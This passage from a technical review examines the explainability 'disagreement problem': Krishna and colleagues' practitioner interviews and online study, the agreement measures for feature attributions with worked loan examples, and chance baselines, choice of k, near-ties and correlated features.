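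The criteria fit some kinds of data better than others. Both interview examples that Krishna and colleagues quote concern loans, where each feature is a column whose name an applicant would understand. They later decided that the top features have no useful meaning for images when the features are single pixels.

### When a change of sign is not a contradiction

One interviewee had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy contributed positively to a loan denial and another in which it contributed negatively. The interviewee called this "a clear disagreement" and said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second.

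By the interviewees' criteria this is a disagreement, but both explanations may be true. Suppose that each past bankruptcy adds 2 points to a linear model's score for denial, that the average applicant has 0.2 bankruptcies, and that this applicant has none. Vanilla Gradient gives bankruptcy an attribution of 2, because one more bankruptcy would raise the score by 2. KernelSHAP with independent features gives it $2 \times (0 - 0.2) = -0.4$, because the applicant's score is 0.4 lower than it would be with the average number of bankruptcies. A data scientist might misread the negative number as meaning that bankruptcies lower the score, and reject a model that treats them as a lender would want.

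The quotation does not name the two methods or give the applicant's record, so it is impossible to tell whether this happened. If the applicant did have a bankruptcy and both methods measured its effect against the same baseline, a change of sign would be much more worrying. The interviewees' criteria cover differences that would change what a user concludes, including some that come from misreading one of the numbers, so they do not separate these cases.

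### Why the raw values did not count

Twenty-four of the 25 interviewees said that raw attribution values from different methods are not directly comparable. They therefore did not treat unequal values as disagreement, though they did count some other differences between attributions.

Their reason was that the methods compute different things. LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP returns Shapley values. Krishna and colleagues wrote that Shapley values sum to the probability of the predicted class, though strictly they sum to that probability minus the average prediction. Either way, a LIME coefficient of 0.3 and a Shapley value of 0.3 need not mean the same thing.

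One interviewee accepted that the values would differ but still wanted "consistent insights", including the same most important features in the same order. This would be a fair demand if the methods differed only in scale, because multiplying every attribution by the same positive number changes neither the order nor the signs.

But the methods differ in more than scale. For a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the feature's difference from its average. In the credit-score example, the multiplier was −0.9 for income and 0.1 for years in the job, which turned $(3, 0.5)$ into $(-2.7, 0.05)$. Different multipliers can reorder the features, and a negative one changes a sign. So the reason for not comparing the raw values is also a reason for caution about comparing their order and signs, which the interviewees did want to match.

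The interviewees may not have known this. Krishna and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists do not understand interpretability tools well. The interviews are good evidence of which differences users notice and care about, but users' expectations don't determine which differences are errors.

### The online study

In the second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on, although the list of contributions in the preprint gives the number of participants as 24. Thirteen of the participants were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 12 were data scientists or engineers at three firms.

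Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews, so the two studies had 38 participants between them. These 12 were presumably the ones from industry, since all the interviewees worked for companies. If so, the only new participants in the online study were 13 academics.

The explanations came from a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that shares its name with the software that scored their risk of reoffending. The network learned to predict whether the software had rated a defendant as high or low risk. It used seven features: age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, length of stay in jail, whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. Krishna and colleagues chose COMPAS because seven features are few enough for participants to take in at once.

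The six methods form 15 pairs. For each pair, the researchers showed the two explanations for one defendant side by side, as bar charts of all seven features. Each participant saw five of these 15 prompts and rated how far the two explanations agreed, on a four-point scale from "completely agree" to "completely disagree". Participants who chose anything other than "completely agree" then had to say which explanation they would rely on, or answer "it depends", and give a reason.

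The ratings were:

| Rating | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 4% |
| Mostly agree | 28% |
| Mostly disagree | 50% |
| Completely disagree | 18% |

Twenty-five people with five prompts each can give at most 125 answers, or about eight per pair of methods. Everyone who saw Vanilla Gradient beside SmoothGrad said the two agreed at least to some extent, and everyone who saw Vanilla Gradient beside Integrated Gradients said they disagreed. For these two pairs, people's judgments match both the results for the linear credit-score model and the measurements Krishna and colleagues made on COMPAS.

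The instructions probably encouraged participants to see conflict. An introductory page briefly described the six methods and linked to their papers. It also said that a large positive bar meant the feature had contributed greatly to the correct prediction, and a large negative bar meant it had been misleading. This is roughly right for KernelSHAP but wrong for Vanilla Gradient, whose bars show how the output would respond to a small change in the feature. A participant who took the instructions literally would treat the two charts as conflicting measurements of the same thing, even when they correctly measured different things. The page did warn that the two charts had different scales.

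### Which explanation people chose

Participants favoured KernelSHAP, choosing it in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared. They chose Gradient times Input in only 7.0 per cent of those involving it. Picking at random among the three possible answers would give every method about 33 per cent. There was no consensus on most prompts, and 38 per cent of all answers were "It depends".

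Some of these choices concern mild cases, because participants who had rated a pair as "mostly agree" also had to choose. These ratings made up more than a quarter of the answers that led to the second question.

The data scientists' reasons for choosing a method had little to do with the network. Among those who chose KernelSHAP, 36 per cent said it suits tabular data, 25 per cent said it was familiar, and 14 per cent thought it a better algorithm overall. These percentages are consistent with 10, 7 and 4 answers out of 28. Suitability for tabular data was also the reason given by 54 per cent of those who chose LIME. Among those who chose Integrated Gradients, 86 per cent cited its paper, which they thought showed improvements on earlier methods. SmoothGrad was the only method for which most of the reasons (58 per cent) referred to the explanation on the screen, for example that the directions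 of the bars seemed right.

KernelSHAP had one advantage here. Seven features give only $2^7 = 128$ combinations, so Krishna and colleagues could evaluate all of them and avoid its usual sampling error. None of the participants they quote mentioned this advantage.

Academics and people in industry chose somewhat differently:

| | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Chose KernelSHAP in a disagreement | 60% | 80% |
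| Reason: the method's paper or theory is better | 25% | 42% |
| Reason: the explanation matches intuition | 40% | 26% |
| Reason: LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data | 7.5% | 26% |

When comparing KernelSHAP with Vanilla Gradient, everyone from industry chose KernelSHAP, while the academics split between KernelSHAP and neither. Krishna and colleagues interpreted the second row as showing that industry puts more emphasis on theoretical rigour. The quotations suggest a weaker conclusion. One participant from industry picked Integrated Gradients because its paper "seems more rigorous", which describes the paper's reputation or style rather than whether its theory fits the question at hand. The groups are also very small, and each person gave up to five answers, so one person with a firm preference could noticeably change the percentages.

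Choosing by intuition is the most troubling of these habits, because data scientists use explanations partly to check whether a model relies on the wrong things, as the interviewee did with bankruptcy. If they pick whichever explanation looks sensible, they will tend to approve bad models, because they discard the explanation that would have exposed the fault. One academic admitted relying on KernelSHAP because it matched a guess that might not be true.

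Intuition could easily mislead people about this network. One participant from industry preferred Vanilla Gradient because it gave positive attributions to features that seem relevant to predicting reoffending, including whether the defendant reoffended within two years. But the network's task was to reproduce the software's risk score, a forecast made before anyone could know whether the defendant would reoffend. The network received that feature as an input and may have relied on it, but people cannot tell whether it did from common sense about what predicts crime.

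The study's totals count different kinds of "it depends" answers together. Some of the people who gave this answer did not know which method to trust. Others wanted to see the feature values, ask an expert or combine the two explanations. One said the choice depended on whether the user wanted to compare the case with a baseline or to understand the model's "immediate local behavior". This is close to the difference between a Shapley value and a gradient, and it is probably the best answer quoted in the study, since it treats the two methods as answering different questions.

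Participants had two bar charts and a short description of each method. They could not query the network, remove a feature to see what happened, or run either method again, so they could judge only by reputation, habit and intuition. The study therefore cannot show that they would ignore better evidence if they had it.

### The 86 per cent

Krishna and colleagues ended the online study by asking participants about their own work, and the answers produced the study's most quoted result. In the preprint, they report that 86 per cent of responses came from practitioners who either used arbitrary heuristics to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. In the journal version, they describe the figure as 86 per cent of the study's respondents.

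The figure comes from 14 people. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods in their work, and 19 of those answered the follow-up questions. The breakdown of how people resolve disagreements covers 14:

| How they resolve disagreements | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics, such as a favourite method | 50% | 7 |
| Unsure, or do not resolve them | 36% | 5 |
| Other measures, such as faithfulness | 14% | 2 |

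The 86 per cent figure represents 12 of 14 people, and those 12 were slightly less than half of all participants. Even for a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 60 to 96 per cent. At least two of the 14 must have been academics, because only 12 participants came from industry.

Some of the seven who used heuristics may have had better reasons than the word "arbitrary" implies. Their reasons included ease of implementation, recent publication and good documentation, none of which makes an explanation more accurate. But some reasons were theoretical results, and one person used rules of thumb based on findings in research papers. Whether those rules are arbitrary depends on the findings. Moving two such people out of the group would lower the total from 86 to 71 per cent.

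In the preprint's abstract, Krishna and colleagues say that there do not seem to be any principled, well-established approaches that practitioners use. In the 2024 abstract, they say instead that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics", a weaker claim that fits the evidence better. They warn in both abstracts that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations, but neither human study checked whether the explanations people relied on were wrong.

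Several people who work with these methods asked researchers for guidance, and only two of the 14 mentioned testing an explanation's faithfulness. A larger survey could find a quite different percentage, but it would probably not find that nearly everyone had a sound procedure.

### How the researchers picked the pairs

People judged 68 per cent of the pairs to disagree, but that share depends on which defendants Krishna and colleagues picked for the prompts. They give three different accounts of how they made the selection. In the 2022 text, they say they picked prompts to show various levels of agreement. In the main text of the 2024 version, they say they selected the pairs to ensure high disagreement, and in an appendix to that version they give maximum rank correlation as the criterion.

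Each account changes what the 68 per cent means. If the researchers selected for high disagreement, the figure is too high to represent ordinary cases, and participants mostly confirmed disagreement that had already been selected for. If they chose the defendants on whom each pair of methods had the highest rank correlation, the figure is too low. If they chose defendants with a range of disagreement, the figure depends on that range. "Maximum" may be a slip for "minimum", which would reconcile the appendix with the 2024 text but not with the preprint.

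Under any of the three accounts, 68 per cent is not an estimate of how often people see disagreement between methods. Each pair of methods also appeared with only one defendant, so a poor rating might be due to the defendant and not the methods. This uncertainty affects the choices and reasons less, because they concern what people do once they have seen a disagreement. But people might still answer "it depends" more often when a pair differs sharply than when it differs slightly.

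### The name and the claim to be first

Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, credit Krishna and colleagues with coining the phrase "the disagreement problem" in this paper. They write that when methods disagree about which features matter, practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust.

Krishna and colleagues also claimed to be the first to study the problem. This is harder to accept, because Neely and colleagues had measured disagreement among attribution methods the year before in *Order in the Court: Explainable AI Methods Prone to Disagreement*. The first version of Krishna and colleagues' preprint did not cite that paper.

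In the next version, dated 9 February 2022, Krishna and colleagues do cite Neely and colleagues' paper, as the closest earlier work. They correctly point out that Neely and colleagues used only rank correlation, did not ask practitioners what disagreement means, and did not study how people resolve it. Yet in the introduction they describe their own work as the first "to highlight the disagreement problem" and to determine how far it occurs in the real world.

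Neely and colleagues had already highlighted disagreement between methods, and Lai and colleagues and *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* had measured the overlap between methods in 2019. Krishna and colleagues added the interviews, the criteria drawn from them, and the attempt to find out what people do when methods disagree. In the 2024 abstract, they repeat that there is "little to no research" on when explanations disagree and how people resolve it, although other researchers were also studying the subject by then.

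The name also changed the subject slightly. Neely and colleagues had asked whether low agreement shows that a method is bad, a question for people who design and test methods. Krishna and colleagues describe the disagreement problem as one faced by a user who has two explanations and must decide which to rely on. A user who knows that one number is a gradient and the other a Shapley value may not need to choose between them, however different they are.

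## The six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned the four interview criteria into six measures for comparing two attributions, and added three softer versions in 2024. On all nine, lower values mean more disagreement. The measures use only the rank and sign of each feature's attribution, because nearly all the interviewees had said that raw values from different methods are not comparable.

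Suppose a model uses seven features to decide a loan application, and two methods explain the decision by giving each feature a number. A positive number means the feature pushed towards approval.

| Feature | Method A | Method B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.50 | +0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.40 | −0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit history | +0.30 | −0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Savings | +0.20 | +0.3 | 4 | 5 |
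| Age | −0.10 | −0.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Job | +0.05 | +0.4 | 6 | 4 |
| Region | +0.02 | +0.1 | 7 | 7 |

The ranks go by size and ignore sign.

### Measures for the top features

Let $T_k(E)$ be the set of top-k features in explanation $E$, $r_E(i)$ the rank of feature $i$, and $s_E(i)$ its sign, which can be positive, negative or zero.

Feature agreement corresponds to the most common criterion in the interviews, that two explanations disagree if they have different features at the top. It is the share of the top-k features that they have in common:

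$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(A,B,k) = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 3$, both methods pick income, debt and credit history, so feature agreement is 1. The hit_rate that Shin and colleagues used in 2021 is the same measure with $k = 10$. Lai and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which gives the same information on a different scale. If feature agreement is $a$, Jaccard similarity is $a/(2-a)$, so two lists that share half their features have a feature agreement of 0.5 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.33.

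Rank agreement corresponds to the criterion about the order of the top features. It counts only the shared features that have exactly the same rank in both explanations:

$$\text{RankAgreement}(A,B,k) = \frac{|\{i \in T_k(A) \cap T_k(B) : r_A(i) = r_B(i)\}|}{k}.$$

Income and debt swap places between A and B, and credit history is third in both, so rank agreement is 1/3.

Because rank agreement requires an exact match in position, a small shift in ranking can reduce it to 0. Suppose a third method, C, ranks job first and then follows A's order: income, debt, credit history, savings. A and C share four of their top five features, in the same order, but each is one place lower in C, so rank agreement is 0. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) took several measures from Krishna and colleagues but used rank correlation over the whole feature set instead of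 rank agreement.

Sign agreement corresponds to the criterion about direction. It counts the shared features that have the same sign:

$$\text{SignAgreement}(A,B,k) = \frac{|\{i \in T_k(A) \cap T_k(B) : s_A(i) = s_B(i)\}|}{k}.$$

Income is positive in both explanations and debt is negative in both, but credit history changes sign, so sign agreement is 2/3.

Signed rank agreement combines the three criteria. A feature counts only if it is in both top-k lists with the same rank and the same sign:

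$$\text{SignedRankAgreement}(A,B,k) = \frac{|\{i \in T_k(A) \cap T_k(B) : r_A(i) = r_B(i),\ s_A(i) = s_B(i)\}|}{k}.$$

Here it is 0. Credit history is the only feature with a matching rank, and it is also the only one whose sign differs.

Signed rank agreement cannot exceed rank agreement or sign agreement, and neither of those can exceed feature agreement. So when Krishna and colleagues report that explanations disagree more on the stricter measures, the definitions guarantee part of the result. A low sign agreement is also ambiguous, because a feature missing from one list lowers the score as much as a feature whose sign differs. Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement gives the share of common features whose signs match, which separates the two cases. With $k = 5$, A and B share four features (income, debt, credit history and savings), three of which have matching signs, so sign agreement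 is 0.6 and the share among common features is 0.75.

A low score does not show that either explanation is wrong. In the linear credit-score example, the exact attributions from Vanilla Gradient and KernelSHAP have a sign agreement of 0 with $k = 1$. *GRANITE* (2026) later included the cause of a difference in its definition of disagreement, so that two explanations disagree only if they differ because of the masking rule or the treatment of interactions between features.

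### Measures for features of interest

The fourth interview criterion was the relative order of features the user cares about. Krishna and colleagues provide two measures for it, which take a set of features $F$ that the user chooses and do not involve $k$.

Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient for the $n$ features in $F$, ranked from 1 to $n$ within $F$. When $F$ contains all seven loan features, the ranks of income, debt, savings and age each differ by one place, and the rank of job differs by two. The squared differences add up to 8, so the coefficient is $1 - 48/336$, or 0.857.

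Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order:

$$\text{PairwiseRankAgreement}(A,B,F) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}\bigl[o_A(i,j) = o_B(i,j)\bigr].$$

Here $o_E(i,j)$ is 1 if feature $i$ is more important than feature $j$ in explanation $E$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true. Seven features form 21 pairs. A and B order three of them differently: income and debt, savings and job, and age and job. Pairwise rank agreement is therefore 18/21, or 0.857.

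The two scores are equal here by coincidence. Pairwise rank agreement runs from 0 to 1, while Spearman's coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Pairwise rank agreement is more closely related to Kendall's coefficient, $\tau$, which without ties is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, or 0.71 for this pair. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes a method for attributing predictions to correlated features, reports a discrepancy of $(1-\tau)/2$. Without ties, this is the share of pairs in opposite orders, or 1 minus the pairwise rank agreement.

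Pairwise rank agreement and Spearman's coefficient fit the interview criterion only if $F$ is the set of features the user cares about. Krishna and colleagues used all the features in their experiments on tables and text. An applicant who wants to know whether income or debt mattered more gets opposite answers from A and B. If $F$ contains only those two features, pairwise rank agreement is 0 and Spearman's coefficient is −1. Over all seven features, both scores are 0.857 because most of the other pairs agree.

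The definition of rank correlation does not specify whether to rank features by absolute value or by signed value. For the loan features, Spearman's coefficient is 0.857 when they are ranked by absolute value and 0.607 when they are ranked by signed value.

When features tie, the score depends on the order of the columns. LIME often gives several features a weight of exactly zero. Suppose it does so for savings and region, while KernelSHAP ranks savings higher. If the program lists savings first, $o$ is 0 for LIME and 1 for KernelSHAP, and the pair counts as a disagreement. If the program lists region first, $o$ is 0 for both, and the pair counts as an agreement. The usual definition of Kendall's coefficient, which *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) gives, avoids this by counting a tied pair as neither.

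Ties can affect the top-k measures too. If LIME has only three non-zero weights and $k$ is 5, the sorting routine determines which two of the remaining features enter the list. Few papers state how they handle ties, but Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) specify in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that exact ties keep the order produced by the software's default sort.

### Softer versions from 2024

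Weighted rank agreement gives partial credit to a shared feature whose rank differs slightly:

$$\text{WeightedRankAgreement}(A,B,k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)}\left(1 - \frac{|r_A(i) - r_B(i)|}{k}\right).$$

With $k = 3$, income and debt each move one place and score 2/3, and credit history scores 1. The total is 7/3, and dividing by 3 gives 7/9, or 0.78, compared with 1/3 for rank agreement. The measure also corrects the score in the example where method C put job first, raising it from 0 to 0.64.

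Krishna and colleagues observed that explanations agree more on this measure than on rank agreement. This result was inevitable, because an exact match gets full credit on both measures, while any other shared feature gets partial credit only on the weighted one. The partial credit is also generous, since two explanations with the same five features in exactly opposite orders score 0.52.

Top-k pairwise rank agreement and top-k rank correlation are the two measures for features of interest with a particular choice of $F$:

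$$F' = T_k(A) \cup T_k(B).$$

This $F'$ contains every feature that is in the top $k$ of at least one explanation. It leaves out the many unimportant features that Neely and colleagues objected to including in full rankings. For A and B with $k = 3$, $F'$ contains income, debt and credit history. Two of the three pairs keep their order, so top-k pairwise rank agreement is 2/3, and top-k rank correlation is 0.5. Both are lower than the scores over all seven features, because the lower-ranked features had hidden part of the difference at the top.

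### What two random rankings score

Whether a feature agreement of 0.7 is high depends on what two unrelated rankings would score. The chance levels below follow from the definitions by counting and are not from Krishna and colleagues' paper. They hold when the two methods rank $d$ features independently, with every order equally likely.

If B ranks the $d$ features uniformly at random, each feature in A's top $k$ has probability $k/d$ of also being in B's top $k$. The expected feature agreement is therefore $k/d$.

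The expected rank agreement is $1/d$ for every $k$. At each position, B has the same feature as A with probability $1/d$, so the expected number of matches among the first $k$ positions is $k/d$, and dividing by $k$ gives $1/d$.

If each sign is also a fair coin toss, a shared feature has matching signs half the time, so expected sign agreement is $k/(2d)$ and expected signed rank agreement is $1/(2d)$. Two random orders agree on any given pair half the time, so expected pairwise rank agreement is 1/2. Spearman's coefficient has an expected value of 0, because every order is as likely as its reverse and reversing one list changes the sign of the coefficient.

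Summing the partial credit over all combinations of ranks gives weighted rank agreement an expected value of $(2k^2+1)/(3kd)$ by chance. For the two top-k measures on $F'$, the values expected by chance are below 1/2 and 0, because the two explanations must put a feature that is only in A's top $k$ and a feature that is only in B's top $k$ in opposite orders. If the lists share $m$ features, there are $(k-m)^2$ such pairs, and the remaining pairs split evenly on average between the same order and opposite orders. Averaging over the possible values of $m$ gives the figures in the table.

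| Measure, for seven features | A and B, k = 3 | Random, k = 3 | A and B, k = 5 | Random, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Weighted rank agreement | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Top-k pairwise rank agreement | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
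| Top-k rank correlation | 0.50 | −0.41 | 0.77 | −0.16 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all features | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation, all features | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

With $k = 3$ and seven features, unrelated rankings would average a top-k rank correlation of −0.41, so a correlation of 0 shows much more agreement than expected by chance.

These are averages, and the score for a single prediction can be far from them. With seven features, two random orders reach a Spearman coefficient of 0.857 or more about 1.2 per cent of the time, and they share all three top features about 2.9 per cent of the time. Averages over hundreds of predictions vary much less, provided the rankings are random for each prediction. If each method instead returned one fixed ranking for every input, the two methods would get the same score every time, and that score could be high or low by chance.

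There are also sensible references besides uniformly random rankings. Hwang and colleagues studied the instability of SHAP across repeated runs, and pointed out that a top-k Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) of 0.4 means little without a reference. They chose a stricter reference than uniformly random rankings, the Mallows model, which starts from a shared ranking and disturbs it. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $q^{t}$, where $t$ is the number of pairs it reverses relative to the shared ranking. With $q = 0.4$, each additional reversed pair makes a ranking 0.4 times as likely. They simulated 20,000 pairs of rankings for each of three values of $q$ (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5) and took the smallest of the three average distances as the threshold.

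A score above the uniform level shows that two methods have something in common, while a score below the Mallows level shows that they differ more than noisy copies of one ranking would at the noise level the researcher chose. Hwang and colleagues chose values of $q$ around 0.4 because that roughly matched the variability they had observed, so their threshold partly depends on the data they were judging.

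Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, built a baseline by comparing each method's scores with a copy shuffled among the words of the sentence. Shuffling keeps the spread of the scores but removes any link to particular words. In one setting, Integrated Gradients scored 0.60 against its own shuffled copy and only 0.58 to 0.59 against the other methods. Their scale runs from 0.5 to 1, so without this baseline, a reader might have taken 0.58 for moderate agreement.

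### The 0.75 and 0.50 thresholds

In the 2024 version of their paper, Krishna and colleagues call disagreement non-trivial when a score is below 0.75, and they use 0.50 as a second, lower threshold. For the COMPAS dataset, they computed the top-k measures with $k = 5$ out of seven features. Two random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or about 0.71, so a pair of methods can reach 0.75 while agreeing only slightly more than chance.

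Two lists of five features drawn from the same seven must share at least three, so the feature agreement for one prediction can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Two random rankings score 0.8 or 1 slightly more than half the time (11 times in 21). An average of 0.6 is the lowest possible, though it may sound like a fair amount of agreement.

The same thresholds differ considerably in strictness when applied to the other measures. A rank agreement of 0.50 would be three and a half times the chance level of 0.14 but still well short of 0.75. For pairwise rank agreement, 0.50 is the chance level, and 0.75 corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of 0.50. For Spearman's coefficient, 0.50 is halfway between chance and a perfect match. A claim that two methods disagree on "most measures" because most scores are below 0.75 would therefore combine some strict tests with a very lenient one.

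The label "non-trivial" can still be right for a low feature agreement. If two methods score 0.70 on COMPAS with $k = 5$, their top features overlap no more than they would by chance, and a user has good reason to worry. The lenient threshold is more likely to hide disagreement than to exaggerate it.

Subtracting chance makes scores easier to compare. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of how different models explain the same street scenes, used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. For two top-k lists it simplifies to

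$$\kappa = \frac{\text{FeatureAgreement} - k/d}{1 - k/d}.$$

On this scale, a feature agreement of 0.75 becomes 0.125 when the top five of seven features are compared, and 0.66 when the top 11 of 43 words are compared.

### The choice of k

Nothing in the definitions determines $k$. The interviewees said they usually look at the top 5 to 10 features, which is a reason to choose $k$ in that range, but COMPAS has only seven features altogether. For A and B, feature agreement changes with $k$ as follows:

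| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Chance level | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Kappa | −0.17 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1 |

The same two explanations disagree completely at $k = 1$ and agree perfectly at $k = 2$. Feature agreement rises from 0.75 at $k = 4$ to 0.80 at $k = 5$, but kappa falls because the chance level rises faster than the score. At $k = 7$, feature agreement is 1 for any two explanations.

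This makes it hard to compare studies. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) used the top 4 of 16 features on one dataset and the top 8 of 30 and 34 on two others, so chance feature agreement was close to 0.25 on all three. A feature agreement of 0.7 would be strong evidence that two methods have something in common in those experiments, but no evidence of this on COMPAS with $k = 5$.

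In text the problem arises within a single dataset, because sentences differ in length. Krishna and colleagues used $k = 11$ for news, a quarter of the average sentence length. The chance level is therefore about 0.25 in a sentence of average length, but 0.73 in one of 15 words. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) uses sentence pairs of 5 to 113 tokens (words or pieces of words). People highlighted about four tokens on average, so $k = 4$ is a natural choice, but it gives a chance level of 0.8 in the shortest pair and 0.04 in the longest.

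A fixed $k$ also does not depend on where the scores drop. If the third and fourth features score 0.30 and 0.29 and the fifth scores 0.02, a $k$ of three separates two features with nearly equal scores, and a $k$ of five includes a feature that hardly matters.

Kamp and colleagues therefore let each method choose its own $k$ for each sentence. A token counts as important if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and the sentence average. On average, $k$ was 4.5 for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Lists of unequal length have no common $k$ to divide by, so they instead calculated the share of methods that pick each token and averaged it over all tokens picked by at least one method. For two lists of equal length, this equals $1/(2-a)$, where $a$ is feature agreement, so the scale starts at 0.5.

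Choosing $k$ this way raised the agreement of Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input with the other methods, compared with a fixed $k$ of 4. But longer lists agree more by chance. When Kamp and colleagues added the shuffled reference in 2024, only these two methods failed to score above it. The researchers then raised the threshold for an important token from the average of all scores to the average of the positive ones. That shortened the lists to between three and five tokens on average, and every method scored above its reference.

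Rank-biased overlap, which Hwang and colleagues used, avoids the need to choose a single $k$. It averages the feature agreement at $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, giving less weight to larger $k$. With their weights, A and B score 0.82, and random rankings of seven features average 0.66. The researcher still has to choose how quickly the weights shrink.

### Near-ties and the size of attributions

Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between scores, so the top two features are one rank apart whether they score 0.90 and 0.10 or 0.51 and 0.50.

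Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) illustrate this in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* with invented scores for the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the six other words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06. A second method gives "great" 0.80 and the others scores that fall from 0.06 to 0.01. Both methods give "great" by far the highest score, but they rank the other six words in opposite orders. The 15 pairs among those six words all disagree and only the six pairs that include "great" agree, so Kendall's coefficient is $(6-15)/21$, or −0.43.

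They recommend Pearson's correlation instead, which compares the scores themselves and is 0.99 for this sentence. It ignores differences in scale, so multiplying all of one method's scores by ten does not change it. The example supports their recommendation, but their evidence from real networks is weaker. They found that Pearson's correlation was consistently higher than Kendall's coefficient, and took this as a sign that near-ties had lowered Kendall's.

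Kendall's coefficient is usually lower than Pearson's even without near-ties. If the two sets of scores jointly follow a normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of $r$, Kendall's coefficient is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$. For DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on one dataset, Jukić and colleagues report 0.64 for Pearson and 0.43 for Kendall, and the formula gives 0.44. On IMDb reviews they report 0.60 and 0.28, and the formula gives 0.41, so near-ties may explain some of the shortfall. Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness, because one very large score can determine the result. The 0.99 comes almost entirely from "great", and it would barely change if the two methods scored the other six words in the same order.

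Near-ties affect the top-k measures when they fall at the edge of the list. With $k = 3$, if the third and fourth features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in either score can swap the two features and change feature agreement by 1/3. Hwang and colleagues found something similar when they ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on one credit model with different reference data. The distance between the attribution values almost never exceeded its random reference, but the leading feature differed in 42.9 per cent of the comparisons between runs.

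Whether such a change matters depends on how the explanation is used. If a bank gives an applicant only the main reason for a refusal, the applicant will care that a second run would have given a different reason, however close the scores were. A developer who reads both scores would see that the two features mattered about equally, and probably wouldn't call it a disagreement.

The measures ignore the size of attributions because units differ between methods, but they also ignore the proportions within each explanation, which have no units. Debt makes up 30 per cent of method B's total absolute attribution. If its value were −90 instead of −0.9, it would make up 98 per cent, but all nine measures would return the same scores. Similarly, sign agreement counts one mismatch whether a top feature changes from +0.5 to −0.5 or from +0.001 to −0.001.

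### Features that can stand in for each other

All the measures treat features as unrelated labels. Suppose a loan model receives both monthly salary and annual income, which rise and fall together. If one method ranks monthly salary first and another ranks annual income first, feature agreement with $k = 1$ is 0, though an applicant would understand both explanations the same way.

*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) handled correlated features by grouping them. It compared explanations of different classifiers rather than different methods, but the same approach works for methods. On two datasets, it clustered features with a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7, and counted two explanations as agreeing when their top features were in the same cluster. *MCIR* reports a group score alongside the exact score, not as a replacement for it.

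In text, neighbouring words can play the same role, so two methods can select the same phrase but different words within it. Kamp and colleagues looked at two-word phrases that several methods had picked out, each consisting of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". Vanilla Gradient nearly always selected the noun. In about half of those cases, Gradient times Input selected the determiner.

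When Kamp and colleagues counted phrases instead of words, average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Part of this rise was due to chance agreement, which they estimated rose from 0.54 to 0.57 because a sentence has fewer phrases than words. The margin over chance still grew from 0.07 to 0.12, so the methods agree more on which phrase matters than on which word does.

Grouping correlated features can also hide a real conflict, because features that are correlated in the data may not be interchangeable in the model. Suppose postcode and ethnicity are strongly correlated among a bank's applicants, and the model uses only postcode. An explanation that attributes its decisions to ethnicity is wrong, and the bank's lawyers would want to know which feature the model used. A measure that puts both features in one cluster would score the right and wrong explanations as a perfect match.

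## How much disagreement has been measured

Krishna and colleagues applied their six measures to explanations of models trained on four datasets, and later papers on disagreement usually start from their results. Other researchers have since measured disagreement in software engineering, medical records and text summaries. Scores range from about 0 to above 0.9, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers compared and how they scored it.

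### Six methods on four datasets

| Data | Features | Models | Predictions explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants) | 7 | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | 1,482 |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 20 | The same four kinds | 200 |
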